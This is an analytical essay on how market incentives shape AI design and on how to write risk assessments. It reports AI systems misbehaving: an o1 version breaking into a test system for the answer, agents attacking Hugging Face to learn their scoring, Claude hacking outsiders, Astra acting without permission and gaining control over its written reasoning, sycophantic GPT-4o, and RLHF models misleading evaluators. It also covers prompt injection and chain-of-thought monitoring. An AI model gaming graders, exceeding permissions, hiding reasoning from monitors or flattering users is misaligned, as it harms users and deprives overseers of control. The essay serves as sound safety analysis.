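A tool gives a person information or advice, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. Google Maps suggests a route for you to drive, whereas a self-driving car takes you there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating the best action and displaying it instead of carrying it out.

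Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agents anyway. The most important is that they are useful. Running a business or a series of experiments means repeatedly choosing actions by their likely results in new situations. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it can plan which data to gather. Second, developers lack training data for most useful tasks, so with current techniques the most efficient way to automate many of them may be to train one general planner and then adapt it. Third, a system that developers train hard enough on some other task may learn to plan as a by-product, if planning helps with that task.

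He uses the flammable table to illustrate the last two reasons, which give companies an incentive to build agents even if no customer cares whether the product is one.

Carlsmith is cautious about assuming that agents will be uniquely useful. He thinks people have often been wrong to assume that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He also describes how a company could automate a chief executive's planning without building a single agent. One system would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combination would still plan like an agent, but people could inspect or replace each part. He writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful.

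The writer Gwern Branwen is much more confident. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents outcompete tools for two reasons. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves 10 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and dropping the check saves 53 per cent. The owner therefore has more to gain from removing the person as the system improves.

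The other half of Branwen's argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up will learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. This holds only if the agent has learned when to decline, as he partly acknowledges. The proof also concerns performance rather than safety, since an agent that can delete a database is more dangerous than a tool that cannot, even if the agent could decline to do so.

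Eric Drexler reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that customers value AI for its services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability at once. Developers could therefore meet all demand with many specialised systems, including systems that develop new services. They could test each component separately, reuse the reliable ones and set independent systems to check one another's work. Drexler thought a single self-modifying agent would be harder to build and would add little. He nevertheless expected someone to build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. On his account, ambition and curiosity could lead people to build the dangerous design even without a profit motive.

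By 2026 both had supporting evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that companies had released or substantially upgraded 24 of them during 2024 and 2025. The index includes only highly autonomous products, so it doesn't measure agents' share of the whole market. On its five-level autonomy scale, where the user of a Level 5 system only observes, the AI Agent Index website places agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people set up agents at Level 1 or 2, working closely with the software, but the finished agents often run at Levels 3 to 5, and events can trigger them with nobody present.

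Developers now also describe prices per task, which suits agents. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reported that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Business users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month each on average, which suggests that agents have not yet taken over much ordinary office work. The keenest customers may be the developers themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

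Drexler can reply that these products are closer to his services than to the self-willed agents of older forecasts. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he notes that systems with many components now dominate and that "agentic" workflows organise work on particular tasks. He argues that a system with a bounded task has no reason to seek resources or protect itself indefinitely.

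Drexler seems right about the structure of the products, but that structure has given less protection than he hoped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a bounded evaluation, and the evidence suggests the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring it. Nearly all the products in the index also depend on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Drexler's independent checkers give less protection if they share a model, because they may share its faults.

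### Training for finished tasks

Customers who pay for finished work want agents that do not give up, because an agent that stopped at the first error message would be nearly worthless to them. Reinforcement learning produces this persistence by strengthening whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that its models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

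But some obstacles are there on purpose. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, getting past an access restriction earns the same reward as getting past a broken link. In a 2024 hacking exercise, the target computer failed to start because of a fault in OpenAI's test. An early version of o1 found another way into the test system and obtained the answer from there. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite this case as a sign that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective.

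A developer can deter an agent from ignoring limits with a much smaller penalty if it also rewards the agent for stopping. Suppose that an agent earns 0 for stopping at a limit, while ignoring the limit leads to success, worth 1, in 60 per cent of attempts. If the grader notices the violation in 20 per cent of attempts and applies a penalty of *F*, ignoring the limit earns 0.6 − 0.2*F* on average, so training favours it unless *F* is more than 3. If the developer also gives the agent 0.5 for stopping and explaining why, a penalty of just over 0.5 is enough.

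An agent can therefore be both persistent and restrained, provided that its developer builds graders that recognise restraint. OpenAI evidently did some of this work. It credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the initial training data to the grading of reinforcement learning, and Astra both finished more work than Sol and broke fewer limits in most of the company's tests. But a developer has to think of a limit before it can reward an agent for respecting it. Checking whether a program runs is easy and automatic by comparison, so developers can always produce more training that rewards finishing.

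GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account. It was better at finishing hard tasks and also more willing to proceed without permission, although OpenAI has not said what caused either change. It is also unclear how far this habit spreads in products, and the fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment could not measure that.

### Training for approval

Companies that sell to the public also want people to enjoy using the product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, very sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

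OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

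A modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal gives an accurate answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' clicks make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the accurate answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones.)

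OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of people trying the new version with those of people using the old one, suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. Managers gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

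Users complained publicly within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

In this case the incentive affected both questions. Approval shaped what the model learned, and managers then released it because of the approval it won in A/B tests. A forecaster who separately estimated the chance of a sycophantic model being built and the chance of one being released, then multiplied them, would have gotten too low a number.

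The quick rollback is encouraging, but it depended on flattery so crude that people joked about it. Milder flattery may be good for business. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though those answers left them less inclined to repair a quarrel. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI systems would have enormous scope "to please the people they harm". A company that relies on users' choices will have trouble finding this fault, because users prefer the sycophantic answers.

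### Readable reasoning

For several years, developers' most capable models wrote out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, a safety benefit that took developers little extra effort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and about 40 other researchers, several of them at leading AI companies, described this as an opportunity that could easily disappear. On hard problems, a model of the usual design has to write out its reasoning because the text serves as its working memory. On easier problems it only tends to do so, and that tendency could change.

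Korbak and colleagues saw several ways to lose the benefit of readable reasoning, and developers have a commercial motive for each. If developers do more reinforcement learning that rewards only results, the model's written reasoning could drift away from plain language, because nothing in the training keeps it readable. Developers might also train the reasoning to look good to customers or overseers, which would make it less candid. Or they might adopt designs that do more of the reasoning in the model's internal numbers instead of in text.

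OpenAI took a step in that last direction with Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth". An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each piece of text it writes. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, passes it through some of those layers several times before writing anything. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, and many businesses are complaining about their AI bills. Looped models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for rivals to copy them by training on their written reasoning.

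A model with 100 layers that runs 40 of them four times would perform 220 steps in sequence, instead of 100, before it has to write something, so it could do more reasoning that overseers can't read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a more careful measure of how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, so that companies could report it without publishing the design.

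Sceptics think the alarm about Astra focused on the wrong thing. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that the loops probably run only while the model writes each piece of text, in which case longer chains of reasoning still have to pass through writing. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, adds that looping does not by itself suppress the written reasoning, and that making a model bigger has the same effect as looping it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

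OpenAI's Astra model is harder to monitor than earlier models, whatever the cause. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model through its chain of thought. Astra also scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of how far a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, according to the news site Forkast. A model could use that control to hide its reasoning, but OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Nobody outside the company can tell how much looping, greater ability and training each contributed to the decline.

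Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. If looping halves the cost of computing, a company that refuses to use it pays twice as much as its rivals for the same work, and if it saves 90 per cent, ten times as much. The studies behind these figures may not carry over to the largest models, but the alignment tax on readable reasoning could be far higher than the few percentage points of lost ability that researchers usually measure. It would rise each time somebody found a cheaper unreadable design.

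### When alignment sells

The market also rewards alignment, since a system that ignores what its user wants is a bad product. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists are common on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

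The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time and made up facts about half as often when working from a given text. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. It lowered scores on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. By January 2022, OpenAI had made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers.

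Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a negative alignment tax, where aligning a model also makes it more useful. With under 2 per cent more computing, OpenAI got a better product than it would have by making the model a hundred times larger. Companies all adopted this method, which counts against the claim that they will always neglect alignment.

The usual reply is that customers reward only the alignment they can see. InstructGPT itself gives this some support. During training, OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. When told to be offensive, the finished model produced more toxic output than GPT-3. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study led by Jiaxin Wen, supports the reply more directly. Training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to people with only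 a few minutes to check them, but no more accurate. The evaluators became worse at spotting wrong answers, by 24 per cent on a reading test and 18 per cent on a programming one.

Buyers of AI agents also have little information about how safe they are. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no outside testing that the researchers could find. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. With so few published results to compare, a company can hardly win customers by making its agent safer.

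The reply is slightly overstated, because customers do pay for protection against some faults they cannot see. In prompt injection, for example, a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and a customer may not notice the attack until the money has gone. Yet OpenAI reports that resistance to one form of it rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. Prompt injection is an attack by an outsider, so this is not strictly a gain in alignment, but the incentive is the same. That incentive seems to depend on whether the buyer eventually suffers from the fault and can trace it to the product.

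The model's reasoning also became less readable in the same release. Customers lose nothing obvious when a model writes down less of its reasoning, and they get a cheaper product. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, but if the rule holds, we should expect developers to keep reducing the faults that cost their customers money and to make slower progress on faults that harm strangers, appear only years later or merely make a system harder to oversee. Average alignment scores could improve even while progress on those other faults is slow.

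### Could developers have taken another path?

The history of computing suggests that chance, as well as incentives, shapes which systems get built. If incentives determined every design, asking whether AI can be built safely would only mean asking whether the profitable version can be, and the two questions in this report could not be assessed separately. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, whatever their other merits. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. Progress came after about 2010, when researchers adapted graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did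 similar work with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

Hooker's argument implies that part of the alignment tax comes from past investment in hardware. Companies have since spent enormous sums on chips that suit today's models. A safer design may run five times slower on those chips, though it might have been just as fast on chips made for it. An engineer would correctly measure a large tax, and alternative designs will look more expensive the longer the industry keeps building for the current ones.

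In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that people have real freedom over particular technologies, but that economic and military competition still limits their choices by favouring groups whose technology makes them stronger. Over long periods and large areas, the outcome can look inevitable although nobody was forced to do anything. Japan, for example, neglected firearms for much of the two centuries in which no foreign power threatened it, then modernised its weapons quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

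On this view, some of the four choices are easier to change than others. OpenAI reversed its use of approval signals within days and lost little. A handful of companies make the leading models, so they could plausibly agree to keep reasoning readable, especially if a regulator required it. The demand for agents is much harder to resist, because millions of customers each benefit from them and a country that banned them would fall behind others.

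Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would include estimates of their uncertainty. People could use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

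The design faces Branwen's objection to tools. Anyone with a system that can identify the action that would best achieve a goal can build an agent by adding a short program that carries out that action. The guardrail is the more promising use commercially, because customers can keep using agents and have fewer accidents, and some will pay for that.

Money is the other obstacle. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, started with roughly $30 million in donations. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, nearly 5,000 times as much. If agents are still far ahead of Scientist AI in five years, that will be poor evidence that the safer design was technically inferior. Assessing what can be built requires estimating what the neglected designs could do with comparable funding, and nobody can currently do that with much confidence.

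### Harm without a misaligned system

Incentives may be dangerous even if engineers solve alignment completely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system scheming against them or even disobeying.

They argue that institutions serve people reasonably well today partly because of voting and consumer choice and, less visibly, because economies, states and cultures cannot function without human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour needs those citizens to be healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI does the work and the government taxes AI companies instead, it has less reason to care what citizens want.

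Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the replacement. People who see the danger could turn to the state for protection, but companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence the state. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

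Each system in this story does what its owner intended, so none is misaligned in the sense used here. This risk would remain even if the chance of building misaligned AI were zero. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this process, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing it.

The account is an argument about mechanisms with little direct evidence so far, and it may underrate what aligned AI could do for its owners. Honest and very capable AI advisers could warn voters and shareholders early, and help rival firms or states agree on limits. But people could act on those warnings only if they still had the power to do so, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Their theory can be tested against labour's share of US national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through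 electricity, cars and computers. If AI is different in the way they fear, that share should start to fall and keep falling.

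## How to write an assessment that keeps both questions visible

Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely it is that a misaligned research agent will be in use by December 2028. The agent would work unsupervised for weeks, designing experiments to answer a research question, running them and writing up the results. Developers are openly working towards agents that can do this. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, and OpenAI has said elsewhere that such researchers should work under human supervision on alignment as well as on more capable models. If an assessor gave the ministry only a single probability, the ministry could not tell from it whether to pay for research or write a law.

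### Stating the two claims

The feasibility claim should name a kind of system, a training method and a safety budget, because the answer may change with any of them. For example, suppose a developer trains a research agent mainly by reinforcement learning on finished research tasks, and spends 5 per cent of its computing power on alignment and monitoring. The claim could be that the resulting agent will hide failed experiments or exceed its permissions in at least 1 of every 1,000 tasks. An auditor with the agent's logs could check this, unlike the vaguer claim that "advanced AI will be misaligned". Naming the budget also stops people from mistaking a dispute about spending for one about engineering. Two experts may agree that 5 per cent is too little and 30 per cent is enough, and disagree only about which a company will spend.

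The deployment claim is about what a developer's managers would do if the developer had already built such an agent. They would see test scores, perhaps a few worrying transcripts, and a launch date. The assessor therefore needs to estimate how often the tests would catch the fault, and how often managers would go ahead after the tests had caught it. If the tests miss the fault, the assessor can most simply assume that managers deploy the agent.

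The claim should also specify the kind of deployment. For a research agent, internal deployment matters most, because AI developers have more use for one than almost anyone else.

### Two scenarios

The assessor then lists causes that could change both answers. A close race leaves less time for alignment work and testing, and makes managers less willing to wait. A public disaster or a law that binds every developer could also affect both. Multiplying two overall averages can therefore give the wrong result, so the assessor answers both questions within each scenario and averages only at the end. The numbers in this example are all invented.

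| | Close race (60% likely) | Comfortable lead (40% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is misaligned | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that managers deploy it, if it is misaligned | 80% | 44% |
| Both | 40% | 13.2% |

Weighting the bottom row by the chance of each scenario gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 13.2, or about 29 per cent.

The deployment figures come from the two estimates about tests and managers. In the race, the tests catch 40 per cent of misaligned agents and managers use half of those anyway, which gives a deployment rate of 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. With a comfortable lead, the tests catch 70 per cent and managers use a fifth of those, which gives 30 + 14 = 44 per cent. In both scenarios, the tests missed most of the misaligned agents in use, so a ministry that worried only about reckless managers would be working on the smaller part of the problem.

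The assessor should say what observation would change each number. An audit of two equally able agents, one of which had received far more alignment training, would help in estimating the chance of misalignment. Researchers could estimate the catch rate by planting faults in agents and counting how many the tests find, although natural faults may be harder to find. Only a full record of the agents that failed their tests would show how often managers overrule a warning. The gap between the two leading developers' best models would help identify which scenario we are in.

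A single observation can change several numbers. Suppose a developer finds its research agent misaligned and shelves it. The chance of this is 10 per cent in the race (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) and 16.8 per cent with a comfortable lead (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8). An assessor who sees this happen should therefore lower the probability of the race from 60 to 47 per cent. The forecast for the next agent then falls from 29 to 26 per cent, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about training methods.

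### A new alignment method and a new release law

The next table shows how two changes, a better alignment method and a law, would affect the forecast.

| | Misaligned (race) | Deployed (race) | Misaligned (lead) | Deployed (lead) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 80% | 30% | 44% | 29% |
| New method, direct effect | 30% | 80% | 15% | 44% | 17% |
| New method, with side effects | 30% | 94% | 15% | 65% | 21% |
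| Law on external release only | 50% | 80% | 30% | 44% | 29% |
| Law that also covers internal use, direct effect | 50% | 46% | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| The same law, with more spending on alignment | 40% | 46% | 25% | 24% | 13% |

The new method would cut the forecast to 17 per cent if nothing else changed. But it may remove the faults that were easiest to notice, so that tests catch only 20 per cent of the remaining misaligned agents in the race and 50 per cent with a lead. Managers who trust the method may also overrule more warnings, a form of risk compensation. If they deploy 70 per cent of the agents that tests catch in the race and 30 per cent of those caught with a lead, the forecast rises to 21 per cent. The method is still well worth having, although its effect on deployment cancels almost a third of the benefit.

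A law that requires approval before external release might have no effect here, because a developer refused approval could keep using the agent for its own research. Suppose instead that the law covers internal use and requires outside examiners, who catch 60 per cent of misaligned agents in the race and 80 per cent with a lead. If managers still find a way to use 10 and 5 per cent of the caught agents, respectively, the forecast falls to 17 per cent.

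This law would also affect what developers build. If failing the examination delays them by months, they have a reason to spend more on alignment beforehand, which could bring the forecast down to 13 per cent. They might also train their agents to pass the examination. If that brought the catch rates back down to 40 and 70 per cent, the forecast would rise to 19 per cent.

### What published assessments cover

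Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 comes closer than most company documents to this approach. Its chapter on misalignment defends eight claims. The first four are mainly about the models: they probably lack strong covert capabilities, their known misalignment is likely to do little harm, unknown severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and harm from misalignment confined to some situations should also be low. The fifth and sixth concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The last two concern the quality of the threat modelling and the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model.

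The sixth claim is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment, so the case depends heavily on the third claim. If the chance of such misalignment were 2 per cent and the safeguards worked 60 per cent of the time, there would be a 0.8 per cent chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. If the chance of misalignment were 10 per cent, that figure would be 4 per cent.

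The chapter covers internal and external use separately, and describes a review before internal deployment. But it mostly presents the organisation as a set of monitors, barriers and procedures, and none of its headings is about whether managers under pressure would follow those procedures. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. A reader judging the organisation would want to know what rating would have made it slow down.

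METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports, with very different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

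*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August chapter on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

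METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what the public could learn about the model, as well as affecting what managers might do with it. (METR has also studied several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.)

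The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers the organisation more directly. Developers of the most powerful models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign promise to assess a model's capabilities and propensities, and the conditions of its use, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. They must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed. They must also assign responsibility for risks, provide enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The suggested signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and incentives that discourage the people who assess risk from taking too much of it.

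The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both questions for the industry as a whole, but it reviews research and does not estimate how a particular developer would behave.

| | The model | The organisation | The developer's own incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | In great detail | Safeguards, monitoring and review | Benefits of Anthropic's being a leading developer |
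| Jurkovic and colleagues and METR | Through Anthropic's evidence | Mainly the quality of its risk assessment | Little, apart from disclosing Anthropic's rights over the text |
| EU Code | Developers must assess it | Responsibilities, resources and risk culture | Incentives of staff |
| International AI Safety Report | Research on models in general | Practices across the industry | Market pressures in general |

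No leading developer appears to have published an assessment of how its own incentives might distort its decisions. The nearest thing in Anthropic's reports is an argument for the company's existence. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 concluded that Anthropic's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business let the company do useful things such as informing the world about AI. The report had a section on the benefits of operating as a leading AI company, but none on what Anthropic would lose by holding a model back. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the August report also discusses the benefits of operating.

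Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the incentive more frankly when he answered a critic in October. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he lists costly decisions, including strong biological safeguards and support for California's Senate Bill 53. He may be right, but his theory makes staying ahead a safety measure, and investors also want Anthropic to stay ahead, so the company needs to say what evidence would persuade it to fall behind.

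Securities law has produced some disclosures that safety policy has not. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Risk factors take up 93 of the IPO filing's 335 pages. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

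A useful self-assessment could be short. The developer would estimate what a three-month delay would cost, say whose pay or position depended on the launch, and state in advance which test results would justify the delay. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the launch the day before its developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Such an assessment may soon fit naturally into the structured safety documents that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for before any leading reinforcement-learning run continues. The paper's guidelines already cover operations and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards.

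### Organisational factors in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to include the quality of a plant's management in their risk estimates. The US *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) traced the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could damage a reactor's core and multiplied their probabilities, but it had no good way to account for management.

*Incorporating organizational factors into risk assessment through the analysis of work processes* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) traces tasks such as maintenance from one department to the next. One weak procedure can damage several parts that a risk model treats as independent. Suppose each plant has two backup pumps. In the 90 per cent of plants that are well run, each pump fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and in the others it fails 5.5 per cent of the time. The average is 1 per cent, so an engineer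 who assumes independence will expect both pumps to fail once in 10,000 demands. The true figure is about once in 3,100, and most of those double failures happen in the badly run plants.

The mechanism was convincing, but researchers still had little data linking measures of management to failure rates, and relied heavily on expert judgement. Even Apostolakis, who favoured quantitative risk assessment, listed safety culture in 2004 among the things it handled poorly or left out.

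Regulators also used inspection to address the problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The operator's investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulators required. In 2006, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built safety culture more fully into its routine oversight, in which inspectors look for patterns in what goes wrong and check whether staff feel free to report it.

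An AI assessor can borrow both ideas. It is better to give a range for how managers would behave, backed by inspection evidence, because an exact "culture factor" would be false precision. The assessor should also check whether one manager could weaken several safeguards at once. A company may have a testing team, a monitoring team and a launch committee, but they are not three independent barriers if all three answer to an executive who has promised a launch date.

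### Who gets the blame?

Separating the questions could make it easier for people to avoid responsibility. Engineers and managers may both be telling the truth when the engineers say the agent would have been safe if managers had given them another three months, and the managers say the agent they deployed had passed the engineers' tests.

Companies have already explained failures in ways that favour one question over the other. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the model often attacked even when it said that real people would be harmed, which suggests that a badly configured test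 was not the whole explanation.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is better in this respect. It acknowledges both that the models got round OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, so the attack belongs under both questions.

Dividing the forecast lets the assessor calculate how much each group could reduce the risk, whereas a single figure of 29 per cent gives nobody in particular a reason to act. If managers shelved every agent that failed its tests, the forecast would fall from 29 to 22 per cent. If the tests caught every misaligned agent and managers behaved as before, it would fall to 17 per cent. Doing both would bring it to zero. These reductions overlap, since a harmful deployment requires both a misaligned agent and a decision to deploy it, and either group could have prevented many of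 the same cases, so blame cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

The objection is still partly right, because people can misuse a table that was prepared honestly. One remedy is to make a named engineer responsible for the feasibility estimate, a named manager for the deployment estimate, and the chief executive for the combined figure, so that it is hard for the chief executive to blame either department.

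### Three proposals of late 2026

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The first safety check would examine how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

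This proposal mainly affects what gets built. A monitoring check could make cheap but unreadable designs less attractive, which would change the feasibility estimate before anyone had to decide on a release. It could also affect deployment, because developers would lose less by waiting if rivals had to meet the same standard. In the worked example, lowering the probability of a race from 60 to 40 per cent lowers the forecast from 29 to 24 per cent, with every other number unchanged.

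None of this will happen unless the rules bind developers. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold, the evidence needed to pass, or who could order a pause. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh for an opening proposal, but it is a fair description of the plan's present effect. Perplexity also misses some progress, because reinforcement learning can make an agent much more capable without improving the underlying model's prediction of text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, and those may matter more for research agents.

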